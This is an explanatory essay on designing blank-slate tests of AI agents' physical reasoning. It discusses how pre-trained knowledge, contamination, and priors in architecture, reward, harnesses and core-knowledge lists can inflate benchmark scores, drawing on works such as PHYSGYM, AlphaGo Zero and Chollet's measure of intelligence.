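# Blank-slate tests of physical reasoning: keeping pre-trained concepts out of agent evaluations

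## What a blank-slate test asks of an agent

A blank-slate test, or tabula rasa test, evaluates what an agent infers from its own experience in a test world, with specified prior knowledge kept out. AI researchers use these tests to find out whether a system can discover a fact about its surroundings or already had that knowledge.

A blank-slate test is meant to distinguish an agent that works out a physical rule from one that already knows it. Suppose two agents both report that a pendulum's period (the time it takes to swing out and back) grows with the square root of its length. The first reads this off the textbook formula for small swings, period = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g the strength of gravity. The second, which has never seen the formula, hangs a weight on a 25-centimetre string and times the swing at about one second. It gets about two seconds at one metre and about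 four at four metres. The period doubles each time the length quadruples, which fits a square root. An examiner who sees only the two answers has to give them the same mark.

If a simulator made a pendulum's period grow in direct proportion to its length, the second agent's procedure would find the new rule about as readily as it found the old one, while the formula would give the first agent wrong answers unless it checked. However, the first agent can predict that a pendulum would swing more slowly on the Moon. The second cannot, because it never had the chance to vary gravity. It has only a number (about two seconds for a one-metre string) that already includes the effect of gravity. The second agent would probably do worse on an ordinary physics exam.

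*PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 97 simulated physics problems, uses a pendulum to explain its purpose. If the designer tells an agent that the system is a harmonic oscillator and labels the variables "length" and "gravity", the agent can match the problem to the standard solution. If the designer hides the description and calls the variables var_1 and var_2, the agent has to change the inputs, watch the output and propose a form for the relation. The physics is the same in both versions. A score on one version alone doesn't show much about whether the agent recalled the answer or worked it out, so the informative measure is how far the score falls when the description and labels are removed. *ICPRL* (2026), a paper on learning physical intuition through interactive control, similarly says that question-and-answer tests of physics mainly assess recall of scientific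 knowledge or logical inference from a fixed context.

### The basic terms

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is whatever it acts on, which here is the weight, the string and the clock, real or simulated. An observation is what reaches the agent at a given moment, such as a camera image or a clock reading. Actions here include setting the string's length and releasing the weight. Raw experience is the stream of observations and results of the agent's actions before anyone has labelled or interpreted them.

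Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. They define an environment as ⟨S, A, O, T, Ω⟩: a set S of states, a set A of actions, a set O of observations, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and an observation function Ω that gives the probability of each observation. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, meaning that the agent may not see the full state. The pendulum's state, for example, includes the strength of gravity, which no camera image shows. To learn the physics, the agent must recover enough of T from its actions and observations alone.

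The agent recovers a world model, its internal means of predicting its environment. Warrier and colleagues give the example of someone who cooks regularly in the same kitchen and can judge from the steam when a covered pot will be done, notice when the knives have moved to another drawer, and plan a sequence of recipes. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, tests these three abilities. An agent first explores a small grid world for as long as it chooses, with no reward. It then has to fill in a hidden part of a scene, report when the rules changed, or plan a route to a target arrangement. Withholding the reward during exploration is sensible, since an agent that pursues points can pick up a routine that scores well and learn very little about how the world works. The 517 human participants did substantially better than the five AI models, which Warrier and colleagues attribute to differences in exploration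 and in updating beliefs. Both the people and the models had prior knowledge, however, so the comparison is of how well each learned a new world on top of what they already knew.

The remaining terms describe what an agent brings to the test. Many current agents contain a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. With suitable software around it, it can also answer questions or choose actions. Pre-training is training before the evaluation on a large body of data, usually text, images or video made by people. For a language model, that data normally includes a good deal of physics.

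A concept is a reusable category or quantity, such as object, mass or force, that an agent can apply to new cases. A prior is whatever makes an agent favour some hypotheses before it has seen any data from the test world. In robotics research, a prior can be as basic as a fact about the world. *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (2019) gives the examples that space has three dimensions and that its contents group into objects. Inductive bias is the part of the prior that comes from the agent's architecture and learning rule, not from data. For example, an agent that tries smooth curves before jagged ones when it fits the pendulum timings has a prior in favour of smoothness. This preference is an inductive bias if it comes from the design of the agent's network, but a product of pre-training if it comes from having read many physics papers. Every learner has some inductive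 bias, so "blank" is a matter of degree.

### Where a correct answer can come from

A blank-slate test is meant to give an agent credit only for what it learns during the test. A correct answer can also come from what the designers built into the agent or from what it learned beforehand. If an agent correctly predicts a pendulum's period, for example, a programmer may have typed in the formula, the agent may have read it in a textbook during pre-training, or the agent may have timed the swings.

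In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) treats cognition as a function of four variables, f(a, r, k, e), where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to zero, perhaps a single operation that adjusts weights in response to reward. Everything else would come from e. This scheme separates the built-in from the learned, which was the distinction Marcus was debating. A test of a pre-trained agent also needs to divide e into the reading the agent did beforehand and the experiments it runs in the test world, because otherwise recalling the pendulum formula and discovering it would both count as experience.

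A single answer can also mix the sources. The second agent found the square root for itself, but it needed some notion of length and elapsed time, and the habit of changing one thing while holding the rest still. If it took those from pre-training, the result could still show that the agent can find a new relation between familiar quantities, but not that it arrived at the idea of length unaided. This is why the definition of a blank-slate test refers to *specified* prior knowledge, which the designer has to write down as out of bounds. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes the general case for such accounting, arguing that unlimited priors or unlimited training data let a developer "buy" skill at any given task.

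### From Locke's white paper to AlphaGo Zero

The image of the mind as an empty writing surface goes back at least to Aristotle. Locke gave its best-known modern statement in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), where he supposes the mind to be "white paper, void of all characters, without any ideas", and asks where its ideas come from. He answers that they come from experience, through either sensation of the outside world or the mind's reflection on its own operations.

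The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Locke* (2001) explains that Locke took the mind to be empty of content at birth but equipped with faculties for receiving content and working on it. It can combine simple ideas into complex ones, compare two ideas, abstract a general idea from particular cases, and remember. Marcus cites Locke as the model of the true blank slate, with almost nothing innate, but on the encyclopedia's reading Locke allowed rather more. In Marcus's notation, Locke's value of *a* would be well above the minimum.

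Alan Turing brought the image of the blank slate into computing in 1950, when he compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. Chollet quotes the passage and observes that many researchers now picture the mind as a neural network that starts with random weights and learns its skills from training data. He thinks this picture of the mind is mistaken, but "tabula rasa" in machine learning has come to mean roughly this kind of training from scratch.

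The most famous use of the phrase in that sense concerns AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), write that the program reached superhuman performance "starting tabula rasa". They gave its network random weights and trained it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) on games it played against itself. After about three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network on the moves of human experts. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours. Since both networks had the same architecture, the human examples were evidently unnecessary.

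Silver and colleagues claim less than "tabula rasa" suggests. They say that their Go program had no domain knowledge "beyond basic rules", and they list what it did have: perfect knowledge of the rules, a scoring method, an input shaped like the 19-by-19 board, and the fact that the rules stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected. They include an item if someone would have to replace it before the program could learn a different game of the same general type. A designer of physics tests could apply the same criterion by asking what would have to change in an agent before it could enter a different world.

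Marcus objects that the list leaves out other things the programmers built into AlphaGo Zero. They supplied its tree search, a procedure for looking ahead through possible moves and replies, and the convolutional layers that let its network recognise a pattern anywhere on the board. He argues that DeepMind's earlier agent for Atari video games came closer to a blank slate, since it had no game rules, no tree search, no training data adapted to a particular game, and no representation of the game beyond the screen's pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. He infers that AlphaGo Zero's extra structure contributed to its strength. He suspects that the Atari agent would fail at Go, but had no experiment to show it. The ratings that Silver and colleagues published lend his argument some support. The fully trained program rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network played alone,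 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning three games in four.

For physical reasoning, the important item on the list is the rules. AlphaGo Zero never had to learn what happens when a player puts down a stone, because its search could simulate the consequences exactly. The equivalent in physics would be to give an agent the laws of motion and ask it to become good at billiards. That would be a fair test of learning, but it wouldn't show whether the agent can work out the laws, which is what a blank-slate test of physical reasoning is meant to measure.

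A blank start also doesn't guarantee that an agent learns from what it sees. *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* describes simulated robots that learned to move through buildings, among them a "tabula rasa" agent, with a camera and random initial weights, and a "blind" agent, which received the same fixed image at every step. The tabula rasa agent did not do much better than the blind one in buildings that neither had visited in training, apparently because it had overfitted to the training buildings.

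### Four ways of approximating a blank slate

Researchers can train the agent from random weights, only in the test world, so that it has no earlier experience to draw on. They can limit the training data, for instance by training a language model on text that leaves out the relevant physics. They can mask the task by removing names, descriptions or familiar appearances while leaving the underlying rules unchanged. Or they can put the agent in an altered-law world, where the rules differ from real physics and a remembered formula gives the wrong answer.

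Only masking and changing the laws will work on a finished commercial model, because both alter the task, which an outside evaluator can do without access to the model's weights or training data. *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025), for example, tests large multimodal models, which take images as well as text, by showing them demonstrations that violate known physics and asking them to apply the law behind them to a new scene. Training in the test world and limiting the training data change the agent itself, so they have to happen during its development. The company that owns a commercial model could in principle start again with restricted data, but the test would then be of a different model.

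The methods open to outsiders therefore leave the model's knowledge intact and aim to make it useless or misleading for the task. They may not fully succeed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even after the description and variable names are removed, an agent can still assume that the data follow the kind of equation found in physics. A pre-trained agent that finds the pendulum relation under those conditions has probably found it by experiment, but with knowledge of physics to guide its guesses.

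## Why knowledge from pre-training spoils the test

A pre-trained agent that works out the pendulum relation with physics already in its weights has still given the right answer, and refusing it full credit can look pedantic. The case for refusing rests on a short argument:

1. Designers run a blank-slate test to support a claim about what an agent can infer from experience.
2. A correct answer supports that claim only if the agent would probably have failed without the experience.
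3. A pre-trained agent may well have succeeded without it.
4. So a correct answer from a pre-trained agent is weak evidence for the claim.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise is true of blank-slate tests by definition, but many physics tests have other purposes. A firm that wants its pumps to work has no reason to care whether an agent remembered the flow equation or derived it, so the argument doesn't apply to that firm's tests. The premise is also a little vague, because "infer from experience" covers both finding out whether a particular rod conducts electricity and arriving at the concept of conductivity.

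The second premise is easier to dispute, because an agent can infer something from data that it would have got right anyway. A physics teacher who times a pendulum and fits a curve to the results has inferred that the period varies with the square root of the length, even though she could have written that down from memory. But the premise is about evidence, and her answer alone doesn't show that she made the measurements.

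Checking an agent's actions as well as its answer gives more evidence of its reasoning than checking the answer alone. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is a text-based simulation of elementary-school science in which an agent's sequence of actions serves as its explanation. To test whether a metal fork conducts electricity, for example, the agent has to find the fork in the kitchen, wire it into a circuit with a battery and a light bulb, see whether the bulb lights, and put the fork in a blue box if it does. The simulator then checks whether the actions achieved the goal. But textbooks contain the circuit as well as the answer, so an agent that has learned from them could complete the experiment correctly and learn nothing from it.

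The third premise, that a pre-trained agent would have succeeded anyway, almost certainly holds for the fork but fails for a material the designer has made up, because the agent cannot have read about it. Wang and colleagues reported that the language models of the time could easily give the conductivity of a known material but struggled to describe an experiment to find that of an unknown one. In the simulator, a model with 11 billion weights, trained on science questions and expert demonstrations, did worse than an agent with 1.5 million weights that had practised there for 100,000 steps. Models have improved a great deal since 2022, so these results are a poor guide to what current ones can do. They do show that a model can state a fact without being able to find it out by experiment, and that a high score on familiar materials is little evidence that it can do both.

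### Counting the evidence in bits

Bayes' rule makes it possible to say how much of the work pre-training has done. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A confidence of 95% is odds of 19 to 1. The rule is:

odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the data if it is false)

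The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the data favour the hypothesis. Its base-2 logarithm gives the evidence in bits, and each bit doubles the odds.

Suppose a simulated world runs on one of 1,024 candidate laws, and an agent must reach 95% confidence in the true one, which means odds of 19 to 1. If the agent starts with equal priors, its odds for the true law are 1 to 1,023. It therefore needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 × 1,023 = 19,437, or about 14.2 bits. The table compares this agent with two others whose pre-training has already favoured or disfavoured the true law.

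| Prior probability of the true law | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio needed | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,024 (equal priors) | 1 to 1,023 | 19,437 | 14.2 bits |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.1 | 1.1 bits |
| 0.0001 | 1 to 9,999 | 189,981 | 17.5 bits |

If every measurement gives a result that is twice as probable under the true law as under the alternatives, each one is worth one bit. The agent with equal priors then needs 15 measurements, the agent that gave the true law a prior of 0.9 needs 2, and the agent that leaned away from it needs 18. All three name the same law with at least the required confidence. But the agent with equal priors had to get about 14 bits from the test, while the agent with a prior of 0.9 got about 13 of those from pre-training and only one from the test.

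The last row of the table shows that wrong knowledge can be worse than none. An agent is worse off than one with equal priors whenever its pre-training gives the true law a probability below 1/1,024. This is quite likely if the simulator departs from real physics, because no textbook will then present the true law as correct. An agent that gave the true law a prior of exactly zero could never learn it, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Pre-training can therefore mislead an examiner by making a poor experimenter look good or a good one look poor.

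The examiner can also apply Bayes' rule to the agent, with the hypothesis that it can infer laws from data and the evidence that it named the right one. For simplicity, we assume that an agent with this ability always succeeds. An agent with neither the ability nor any relevant knowledge would guess right once in 1,024 attempts, so a success multiplies the examiner's odds by 1,024, which is 10 bits of evidence. If an agent without the ability would still name the right law from memory nine times in ten, a success multiplies the odds by only 1/0.9, or about 1.11, which is 0.15 bits.

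It would take 66 such successes to provide as much evidence as one success by the agent that knew nothing. The true number is probably higher, because 66 is correct only if the successes are independent, and an agent that remembers one textbook law is likely to remember others.

Real agents don't update exactly by Bayes' rule, and nobody can simply read a prior off a model's weights, so an examiner will rarely have numbers this neat. The examiner can sometimes estimate them indirectly, for instance from the drop in score that *PHYSGYM* measures when the designer hides the names and descriptions.

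### Skill that priors and data can buy

Chollet's point that a developer can raise an agent's skill with priors or training data applies well beyond physics. With enough examples, every new case resembles an old one, so the score is a poor guide to how the agent would cope with a task nobody had prepared it for. Chollet concludes that skill alone can't measure intelligence.

He proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given the priors it started with, the experience it received, and how far the tasks depart from its training. In simplified form:

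intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty runs from near 0, where the best solution to the training cases already solves the test, to 1, where that solution doesn't help. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts the idea more loosely, as the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and structural priors it required. In either version, an agent that draws on ten times as much prior knowledge and experience as another to reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks gets a tenth of the score.

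Pre-training counts toward the denominator of this fraction. For a large language model the total is enormous, and outsiders usually can't measure it. A blank-slate test avoids this measurement by limiting priors to a short written list and counting what the agent observes during the test. Chollet's own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is a set of puzzles, each with a few worked examples. He designed it to require only a small set of priors that people acquire early in life.

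The formal version of the definition has a serious weakness. Chollet measures priors, experience and generalization difficulty with algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, objects that this length depends on the programming language. Generalization difficulty, for example, is the length of the shortest program that turns the training solution into the test solution, divided by the length of the shortest program that writes the test solution from scratch. If these lengths are 1 and 100, the difficulty is 0.01. In another language that makes both programs a million units longer, it is 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, which is almost 1. Changing only the language therefore moves the task from nearly trivial to nearly as hard as possible.

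Gurevich accepts that one could in principle fix a single language with little built-in information. But no program can compute algorithmic complexity, or even approximate it to within a fixed error, and he notes that Chollet proves no theorems with the formalism. He doesn't think this matters much, because the approach can use the mathematics as inspiration. That seems right for test design, since a designer can compare two agents by giving them the same permitted knowledge and the same number of observations, without needing a universal unit for knowledge or observations.

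Other critics question whether the definition describes intelligence at all. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about it, Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) points out that children are in many respects better learners than adults, so the definition seems to imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. He also finds the definition anthropocentric because Chollet takes human intelligence as the standard.

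Chen's objection that learning doesn't proceed at a constant rate is more useful to a test designer. One student may learn the first 90% of a subject quickly and then slow down, while another starts slowly and overtakes her near the end. Which student is more efficient depends on when the examiner stops the test. A blank-slate test has the same problem, and a single score after a fixed number of observations can hide it.

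*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different worry, that a benchmark such as ARC may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. This is a fair warning about any single benchmark, although ARC has since moved away from static puzzles with the interactive ARC-AGI-3. The paper also argues that the best defence of the definition is that high scores on familiar tasks can't show that an agent will cope with a structure its preparation didn't include.

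None of these objections makes skill a good measure of inference. Someone may reject Chollet's definition of intelligence entirely and still accept that a score doesn't show how much of the skill the agent had before the test.

### Memorising an item and having the concept

Most research on whether training data spoil a benchmark concerns contamination, a narrower problem than prior knowledge of physics. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines contamination as any leakage of information that gives a signal for the correct answer to at least one test item. It separates this from "prior task understanding", an ability, learned from other sources, to do the task. Roughly speaking, a model that has studied the subject without seeing the test isn't contaminated.

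This is a sensible place to draw the line for most benchmarks, because they are meant to reward studying the subject. A blank-slate test has to exclude some of the studying as well. A designer might ask for the period of a 73-centimetre pendulum on an invented planet where the strength of gravity is 5.2 metres per second squared. The question is probably not in any training corpus, so contamination isn't a concern. But an agent that knows the small-swing formula can calculate the answer, about 2.35 seconds, without releasing a weight. New numbers prevent the agent from remembering the item, but it can still use the formula and the concepts of length, time and gravity that the formula relies on.

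Experiments on language models suggest that this remaining advantage can be large. Palavalli and colleagues continued pre-training several versions of GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards. Some were trained on the actual test items and others on different items from the same datasets. All then had the same final training for the task. On the summarization tasks, the versions trained only on different items mostly did about as well as those trained on the test items. Replacing the test items with fresh ones would therefore have left most of the advantage in place.

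*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) illustrates how this could happen. A model that has seen three school-level maths problems of a certain type may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 can perhaps complete the next by something closer to muscle memory. The paper uses the term "task contamination" when a benchmark's training examples appear in pre-training data, so it applies the word "contamination" more widely than Palavalli and colleagues do. A blank-slate test would have to exclude the practice problems as well as the answers, so the choice of word makes little difference to it.

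New test items may not fully prevent contamination if they resemble the old ones too closely. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026) studied semantic duplicates, which are training items that restate a test item in different words. The training corpus of the open language model Olmo contained duplicates of 76% of the test items from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and of every item in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. When they trained models on duplicates of some items, accuracy on other items in the same benchmark rose by up to 22 percentage points, and by 10 to 11 points at realistic rates of contamination.

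These gains mostly didn't carry over to other benchmarks that test similar abilities, and training on items that were merely close in topic produced no such gain. So the models seem to have learned a skill specific to one benchmark's kind of question, rather than memorizing particular items or learning a general concept. Someone designing a physics test who writes one pendulum problem and generates a thousand versions with new numbers could easily reward the same sort of skill. Using different kinds of problems is a better safeguard, but it still doesn't remove the concepts learned in pre-training.

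Concepts are also harder to find in the training data than test items are. Developers can search a corpus for text that matches a test item, and methods that use more computation can catch some paraphrases. They have no comparable way to search for the concept of force, which a model could learn from stories about moving furniture as well as from physics books.

### The case for testing agents as they are

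For a large class of questions, agents should be tested with everything they know, as many evaluators would argue, because the agents in use are pre-trained. A school that wants an agent to help with standard pendulum experiments should test it with its textbook knowledge intact, because the school will never use a stripped-down version. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC benchmarks, calls automating most economically valuable work a useful goal and denies only that success at it would measure intelligence.

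The objection is weaker where the agent will meet something new. If a laboratory wants an agent to study a material whose behaviour nobody understands yet, the agent's score on familiar physics could be a poor guide. Pre-training might make it slow to accept the right law, like the agent that needed 17.5 bits. But the laboratory would still be using a pre-trained agent, so it probably wouldn't learn much from testing one with random initial weights. It would do better to test the agent it intends to use on problems where prior knowledge is unhelpful or misleading.

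Others object in principle that using prior knowledge is part of intelligence. Gurevich lists the ability to apply knowledge from earlier tasks among the things that make a system efficient. The agent that began with a prior of 0.9 and checked it with two measurements behaved sensibly, and an agent that started from nothing would have wasted 13 measurements. This objection is a good reason not to treat a blank-slate score as a measure of general intelligence, but it doesn't justify judging an agent's capacity for discovery by a score that mixes discovery with recall.

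A third objection is that people are not tested as blank slates either. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) reviews evidence that very young children have a basic grasp of objects, actions, number, space and social relations. Psychologists disagree about whether this core knowledge is innate or just develops very early, but Luo and colleagues argue that it appears too soon to come from language. An adult who uses a physics simulator has this core knowledge and decades of experience dropping and throwing things, and may also have studied physics.

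The complaint is a strong objection to careless comparisons between people and machines. For instance, Latapie (2025) argues in *Common Sense Is All You Need* that an AI system attempting ARC should have only the minimal knowledge listed in the benchmark's stated assumptions. He supports this partly by noting that people solve the puzzles easily without training on them. But these people know far more than what is on that list. If a machine with only the listed priors does worse than an adult, the adult's extra experience could explain the gap.

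However, keeping specified knowledge out of a test doesn't depend on such a comparison. In a test of whether someone can discover the pendulum relation, a physicist is as unsuitable a subject as a pre-trained model, because both already know it. An examiner would look for someone who hadn't met the relation, but wouldn't mind if that person could already count and recognise a piece of string.

### Which claims need exclusion

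How much pre-trained knowledge a designer has to keep out depends on what the result is supposed to show. To show that an agent is useful on familiar tasks, the designer can leave its knowledge of physics in place but needs test items the agent hasn't seen, preferably of several kinds, so that the score doesn't reflect memory of the questions or skill at one format.

To show that an agent can find new facts with concepts it already has, the designer must keep the facts and anything that gives them away from the agent, but can leave its concepts alone. For example, an agent may know all about batteries and bulbs and still have to build a circuit to find out whether an invented material conducts. To show that the agent can discover a law, the designer must also choose a law that its pre-training didn't favour.

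Testing a claim that an agent can form new concepts requires excluding the most prior knowledge, because the agent must start without the concept. The example of the 1,024 laws doesn't cover this case. It assumes the agent can already state every candidate law and uses data only to shift probability among them. If the true law involves mass and the agent has no concept of mass, the true law isn't on its list. Bayes' rule alone can't add it, however many measurements the agent makes, so the agent has to extend the list to form the concept.

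The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning can't give a mind a more powerful system of concepts, because learning a concept means testing hypotheses about it, and a learner must be able to represent a hypothesis before testing it. Luo and colleagues discuss this argument and find that neither Fodor nor the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget explained how a child's system of concepts becomes more powerful as the child grows up.

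If Fodor was right, even a perfect blank-slate test could only show an agent combining concepts available to it from the start. If a designer kept the concept of mass out of an agent and the agent later used it correctly, that would be some evidence against him, though he could reply that the concept was latent in the agent's design. The same success from an agent that had already read about mass wouldn't be evidence either way.

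## Deciding what the agent may know and how much it may observe

Fodor could reply that a concept was already latent in the agent's design, and this is true to some degree of every learner. An agent can't learn from data without assuming something about how the cases it has seen relate to the cases it hasn't, so a strict blank slate is impossible. The designer can still decide which assumptions to allow, write them down, and give the agent enough experience to learn the rest.

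### Why every learner needs a prior

Suppose an agent sees the bits 1, 1, 1 and has to predict the next one. If all sixteen four-bit sequences are equally likely, 1110 is as likely as 1111, and the agent has no reason to prefer either answer. A rule that copies the last bit seen is right for eight of the sixteen sequences, and so is a rule that reverses it. More data wouldn't help, because 0 and 1 would still be equally likely after a thousand 1s.

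David Wolpert proved general results of this kind in the 1990s, called no-free-lunch theorems. The theorem for learning is roughly that if every possible world is equally likely, all learners do equally well on average on cases they haven't seen. Chollet gives the version for optimization, in which any two algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

One rule can beat another only if some sequences are more likely than others. If each bit repeats the one before it 90% of the time, a rule that always predicts a repeat is right 90% of the time, and a rule that always predicts a change is right 10% of the time. The scores swap if bits alternate 90% of the time. An agent that counts repeats and changes, then predicts whichever has been more common, would eventually do well in both worlds, but it assumes that the proportion of repeats will stay about the same.

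Chollet points out that the theorem weights every possible problem equally, whereas our universe, with its particular laws, is a specialized environment. The theorem therefore doesn't show that all learners are equally good in practice. The designer of a test world also chooses its laws and can choose a prior that makes them learnable, but should declare that prior. Chollet wants test designers to list explicitly every prior they assume, which he says intelligence tests for people never do. In his view, a system with more prior knowledge than the list allows shouldn't take the test, and one with less is at a disadvantage.

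### Where priors enter

The declaration has to cover the whole test, because a designer can pass knowledge to an agent without writing any of it into the agent's code. The main places to check are:

- Architecture. Convolutional layers amount to an assumption that the same rules hold across the whole picture.
- Training data. A network that has only watched films of falling objects has had no physics lessons, but it may have learned that down is a special direction.
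- Reward. If the agent earns points for keeping a ball in the air, the points reveal which object matters.
- Sensors and actions. A control that changes only the length of a pendulum's string reveals that length is a separate quantity.
- Pre-processing. Software that outlines each object has already solved the problem of finding objects. DeepMind's PLATO, a model of intuitive physics, received its objects this way.
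- Answer format. A form that asks for the period "as a function of length" rules out the weight of the bob.
- Choice among runs. An evaluator who knows the answer and reports only the best run has helped to select it.

Marcus objected to the claim that AlphaGo Zero was "tabula rasa" because of its architecture, and his objection applies to physics tests too. For example, convolutional layers could slow an agent down in a simulated world where gravity is stronger on the left of the screen than on the right.

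Priors in the reward are harder to spot. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson described a program that searched for equations to fit the recorded motion of physical systems such as pendulums. They claimed that it had found laws of mechanics without any prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, examined the rule that scored each candidate equation. They proved that the published rule for systems with more than two variables gives every candidate the same score, so it couldn't have guided the search. They then worked out what rule the program had probably used. For an object with position x and velocity v, the rule favours a formula f that comes close to satisfying

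(∂f/∂v) × acceleration ± (∂f/∂x) × v = 0

where ∂f/∂v is the rate at which f changes with velocity alone, and ∂f/∂x the rate at which it changes with position alone. With a minus sign, and kinetic energy in its simplest form, this reduces to Newton's second law. With a plus sign, the system's total energy satisfies it. Hillar and Sommer conclude that the scoring rule contained the physics.

That seems right for the minus sign. The plus sign builds in less, because it makes the left-hand side the rate at which f changes over time, so the rule rewards anything that stays constant as the system moves. Still, physicists had to learn to look for constant quantities. Hillar and Sommer's reconstruction is also a conjecture about what the program did, and the journal *Science* rejected their comment.

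Pre-processing can decide whether an agent succeeds. The games in ARC-AGI-3 show the agent a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and give it no instructions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a language model that ran out of actions on one level when it received the grid as a string of numbers. If the string runs row by row, two cells that touch vertically are 64 numbers apart, and the model has to work out that they are neighbours. When the model had pictures, computed geometric relations and the ability to write its own search code, it finished the level in 6 actions, while a person takes about 10. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the pictures contributed.

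The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, found a bigger effect from a harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages its memory, tools and strategy. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The Foundation infers that the grid format isn't the obstacle, while *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes the difficulty to perception. Both may be right about the games they examined. In either case, the improvement came from something people supplied from outside the model, so a designer should declare it.

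Evaluators can easily overlook the effect of choosing which runs to publish, because each run may be fair by itself. An agent that guesses at random among 1,024 candidate laws has a 62% chance of naming the true law at least once in 1,000 runs. An evaluator who publishes only a successful run has selected it using knowledge of the true law that the agent didn't have.

### Content and method

A designer who wants to find out whether an agent can discover gravity has to exclude knowledge of content, such as the fact that unsupported objects fall. The designer can usually allow knowledge of method, such as knowing that it helps to vary one factor at a time.

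Chollet draws nearly the same line, separating priors about how to learn, such as the expectation that causes have effects and that things change continuously, from priors about what the world contains. He would control only for the second kind, because he regards strategies for turning experience into knowledge as intelligence itself. This is reasonable if the test is meant to measure how well an agent learns. But to claim that the agent worked out scientific method from scratch, the designer would have to exclude prior knowledge of the method too. Testing a language model trained on laboratory manuals couldn't support that claim, even in a world whose laws are entirely new to the model.

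Chollet concedes that the boundary between learning strategies and knowledge is fluid. His example is the brain's system for navigating in two dimensions, which could count as a learning strategy or as knowledge about space. Varying one factor at a time is also a mixed case, because it works best in worlds where factors act independently and so builds in an assumption about the world. If a lamp lights only when two switches are both on, an agent that starts with both off and tries each separately will conclude that neither does anything.

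The controls can also give the agent an experimental method it would otherwise have to learn. Many of the ARC-AGI-3 games have an undo button, and nothing in them moves until the agent acts, so an agent can easily run a controlled experiment by trying one action, undoing it, and trying another from exactly the same position. Someone experimenting with a real pendulum has to learn to release it from the same height each time.

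### Lists of permitted knowledge

Lists of permitted content usually come from the theory of core knowledge, which the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues based on studies of infants. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on solving ARC puzzles, summarizes the version by Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, which has four systems and a possible fifth. Chollet adapted it for ARC, and others have lengthened or altered it. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), for example, counts at least seven systems.

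| List | Permitted knowledge |
|---|---|
| Spelke and Kinzler | Objects, actions, number, space, and possibly social relations |
| Chollet | Objects and elementary physics, agents and goals, small numbers and arithmetic, geometry and topology |
| *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* | Objects, places, agents, numbers, geometry, social groups, other people's mental states |
| *ARC-AGI-3* | Objects, geometry and topology, agents, and basic physics such as gravity, momentum and bouncing |

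These lists are better suited to puzzles than to physics. *ARC-AGI-3* permits gravity and momentum, so success in its games can't show that an agent discovered either. Chollet's entry for objects includes the principle that they don't act on each other at a distance, which is false of magnets. An agent with that prior would find magnetism harder to discover than an agent without it. A designer could reasonably keep or drop the principle, but would have to report which they chose.

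Luo and colleagues report two findings that favour the view that core knowledge is innate rather than just learned very early: even remote cultures share these abilities, and children's brains appear to have specialized networks for several of them. A test designer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the list only covers what the agent may have at the start of the test, however people come to have it.

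The dispute matters more for how to build an agent. Luo and colleagues quote the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 that researchers should build in only general methods that can discover ideas about space, objects and symmetry, not the ideas themselves. Chollet, by contrast, wants core knowledge hard-coded into general AI systems. An agent that finds a law from raw pixels, as Sutton would prefer, has learned more than one that started with objects, but it probably needed more data. Their scores are comparable only if the test specifies what each agent started with.

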